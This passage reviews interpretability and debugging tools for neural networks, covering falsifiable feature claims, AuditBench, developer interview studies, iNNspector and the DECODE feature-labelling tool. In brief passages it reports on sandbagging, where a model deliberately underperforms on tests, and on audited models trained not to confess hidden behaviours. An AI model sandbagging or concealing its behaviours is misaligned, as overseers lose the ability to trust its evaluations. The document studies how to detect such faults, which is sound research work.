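The claim "This feature makes the model flatter people" meets none of these requirements. A developer could instead predict that suppressing the feature will at least halve the number of flattering answers to 200 chosen prompts and change at most 2% of the answers to 200 unrelated ones. This prediction fails if too much flattery remains or too many unrelated answers change.

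Lee and colleagues find that many claims about internal features fall short. Changing a feature often affects several behaviours at once, or affects one behaviour on some inputs but not on similar ones. In one case they cite, researchers used a model's activations on chats to identify a feature for refusing requests, but the feature didn't carry over to text from the web. Several features can also influence the same behaviour, with no principled way to tell which is the real mechanism.

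Their example of the last problem is a translation network whose training data mentions male doctors but no other men. If a unit makes the network choose the masculine form in Spanish, a developer can't tell from the training data whether it responds to doctors or to men. Only a response to doctors would mean that the network infers gender from a profession. The developer could test this with a sentence about a man who has another job, since a unit specific to doctors wouldn't respond to it.

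Lee and colleagues also rate four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and none meets all three standards. Sparse autoencoders get two "maybes" and fail on reproducibility, while displays of attention weights fail on all three. These are broad judgments, and a careful study can do better than its family's rating. For example, researchers studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 predicted the effect of suppressing certain features precisely enough for a test to show that the prediction was partly wrong.

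These requirements help a developer avoid false explanations, but they don't necessarily save time. A developer might carefully show that a set of internal units makes a network pick the top row of a table. That claim may be true and falsifiable, but shuffling the rows would have exposed the same fault in a minute.

### When testing outputs is enough

Some developers therefore argue for testing only a model's outputs, without examining its internals. AuditBench supports this view, since its three most successful tools only required prompting the model and reading its responses. The CheckList study also supports it, and the agents that Chen and colleagues used for repairs could reduce a failure without explaining it.

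Testing outputs is also likely to take less work. A sparse autoencoder has to be trained first, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that its raw output was too long and noisy for their agent, so they had to develop several stages of filtering by trial and error. But the prompts in their best tools took some work too, and someone with only an ordinary chat window can't use prefilling.

The five tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing. With the stronger training, the same kinds of tools lowered the rate by 3.5 points, so the benefit depended heavily on how the models had been trained not to confess.

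Sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, provides better evidence for examining a model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an exercise by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which testing outputs was not enough to identify the sandbagging models. This makes sense because a low score looks much the same whether a model is sandbagging or can't solve the problem.

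A model's outputs may also reveal a fault without revealing its cause. AuditBench gives full marks for naming the behaviour, but a developer may still need to find the training data that caused it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used descriptions of activations to find the training examples behind Claude Opus 4.6's replies in Russian. A developer might also have found those examples by searching the data for replies in a different language from the prompt. Nobody has compared how long each approach takes.

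In a case that Lee and colleagues discuss, popular datasets for deciding whether one sentence follows from another contained a shortcut, because a network could often answer correctly after reading only one of the two. A later study found that networks trained on both sentences don't necessarily use this shortcut, so finding a shortcut in the data doesn't prove that a network relies on it. To check whether it does, a developer can look inside the network, but can also change the sentence that the shortcut ignores and see whether the answer changes.

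It therefore makes sense to start with the network's outputs and to examine its internals when two explanations predict the same outputs, or when the cause of an obvious symptom is unclear.

### What developers ask for

In all these tests, someone has already set up the tool, so the results leave out setup time. When Mudrakarta analysed Neural Programmer, the painstaking part was finding suitable inputs and outputs. A tool isn't much help if preparing to use it takes longer than the analysis time it saves.

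*An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* asked people who maintain networks what they need. Its sign-up survey, used mainly to select people for interviews, drew 228 responses, 172 of which passed an attention check. The findings come from four interviews with academic researchers, one of whom also had industry experience, so they provide useful examples of problems but little evidence of how common each one is.

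The interviewees often debugged with print statements, small tests and their own scripts. One had a script that wrote the details of every failure into a table. Another preferred to ask ChatGPT for code and then refine it. They checked by hand whether data had the right shape at each stage, much like the work Mudrakarta complained about. One noticed that a network did badly on names that sounded typical of a particular ethnic group, then found more data with such names and retrained the network.

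Existing tools could point to a problem, but often didn't help interviewees understand its cause. One interviewee wanted a tool that would respond to a rising test loss by suggesting a lower learning rate or more data. Another found the documentation for Checklist full of jargon. This is presumably the same testing tool that worked so well for Ribeiro and colleagues' participants, so a tool can be useful in a two-hour study and still put people off when they have to learn it on their own.

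They were also sceptical of a single program that tests, debugs and repairs a network. One argued that the more such a program is meant to do, the more assumptions it depends on, and the sooner one of them fails. They preferred separate tools that people can adapt and combine. This is a reason to be cautious about fully automating the seven-step procedure for combining attribution, rules and data diagnosis, although its steps could well be separate tools.

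*iNNspector* (2024) describes an interactive program designed after interviews with three developers. The developers relied on file names, folders and scripts to keep track of different versions of a network. They asked for ways to compare versions, to view a network's design in more or less detail, and to see its activations on single inputs or whole classes. They also wanted warnings about careless mistakes, such as applying the same function twice after a layer.

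The program arranges all this around two graphs. One shows how each version of a network descends from earlier ones, and the other shows the operations inside a single version. The developer can go from the family of networks to one network, then to a layer or unit, and click to apply a tool there. The graph of operations addresses part of Mudrakarta's problem by showing which numbers feed into which, but it doesn't show which of them mean something to a person. In Neural Programmer, someone would still have to realise that the column match was a good input to analyse and that the chosen operations were a better output to explain than the final answer.

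*iNNspector* also gives an example of why heatmaps are not enough. Tesla's driving software once mistook the moon for a traffic light. A heatmap could have revealed the error in advance only if the test pictures had included the moon.

In *Visual, Interactive Deep Model Debugging*, the doctoral thesis that includes this work, Spinner (2024) observes that explanations of a network's errors often fail to connect them to causes in its design, so developers have to guess. Spinner expects the debugging of language models to focus less on design, because most of them share the same basic one, and more on training data and outputs. Spinner therefore adds a tool that displays a language model's alternative candidate continuations, so a developer can see whether the right answer was a close second or not among the candidates.

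### Checking the descriptions of internal features

Developers who look inside a language model usually depend on descriptions that another language model wrote. A sparse autoencoder can have hundreds of thousands of features, too many for people to read examples of each. So one language model describes what a feature responds to, and a language model also scores the description. A mistake made in both steps can go unnoticed.

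Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, present an interactive program that brings people back into this process. It shows an expert the texts that activate a feature, descriptions from three language models, and three scores for each description. The expert then assigns the feature to one of five categories:

- Well explained: the descriptions match what the feature responds to.
- Missed syntax: they omit a pattern in the wording, such as a shared word ending.
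- Missed context: they omit a shared topic or tone.
- Noisy activation: the feature responds to texts with nothing in common.
- Incoherent splitting: two features divide one concept between them arbitrarily.

The categories call for different repairs. Better instructions for the describing model might fix descriptions that miss syntax or context, but a noisy or arbitrarily split feature requires retraining the autoencoder.

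One expert found a feature that responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. Each description looked accurate, but no description of a single feature would have revealed this split. A developer who suppressed the first feature to remove a habit involving "sta" words would unknowingly have missed "state", one of the most common.

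Three experts each spent about two hours on a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features for the language model Gemma-2-9b. They each judged 138 to 168 items by hand, and a classifier extended their judgments to the remaining features. Across the three sessions, 45% to 51% of the features were classed as well explained and 43% to 46% as noisy. If these figures are roughly right, almost half of the features have no clear meaning for a description to capture.

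Kim and colleagues checked the labels against a reference set of 233 features and against a simple program that assigned categories from the scores alone. They measured agreement by macro-F1, for which 1 is a perfect result. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each category, then averages across categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

| Source of the labels | Macro-F1 |
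|---|---|
| Scores alone | 0.36 |
| One expert with DECODE | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Two experts combined | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Three experts combined | 0.62 |
| Only the labels that one expert assigned by hand | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| Only the labels that the classifier added | 0.23 to 0.29 |

The experts' own judgments were much better than the scores, but the classifier did poorly at extending them to other features. The combined result of 0.62 for three experts didn't depend on the classifier, because the reference set consists of exactly the features that at least one of them had judged by hand. It therefore doesn't show that combining experts solves the problem, since results for the other 16,000 or so features would depend on the classifier. The classifier may do somewhat better on those features, because DECODE deliberately gives people many of the ambiguous cases to judge.

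The reference labels are also uncertain. Claude Opus 4.8 and one of DECODE's developers labelled the features separately, and the developer then chose the final labels after reading Claude's reasons. The process that DECODE was meant to check therefore had some influence on the labels used to check it.

People helped most by recognising noise. They identified 67% to 87% of the noisy features, while classification by score alone identified 10% and labelled most of the other noisy features "well-explained". This could matter for the agents in AuditBench and anyone else who uses feature descriptions as evidence.

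The program could also mislead its users. One expert read the descriptions before the texts, looked for the pattern the descriptions mentioned, and later had to reverse three judgments. The other two, who first formed their own idea from the texts, didn't have this problem. Kim and colleagues recommend that such programs show the evidence before the descriptions, which seems sensible for heatmaps and attribution graphs too.

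This case study had no comparison group of experts doing the same work without DECODE. One participant, who had previously judged features in spreadsheets, said DECODE would have been much more convenient. A direct comparison would be to give some experts DECODE and others a spreadsheet for the same two hours, then count the faulty descriptions each group found.

These programs make it easier to compare versions of a network, access its internal values and spot unreliable descriptions of features. They are less helpful to the interviewees who wanted to know what caused a problem and what to do about it. DeepDiagnosis gives such advice, but only for faults in training. Mudrakarta's preparatory work also remains largely manual. Researchers could test a tool meant to reduce that work by giving developers an unfamiliar network, asking them for a sketch like the 35-line one for Neural Programmer,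 and timing them with and without the tool.
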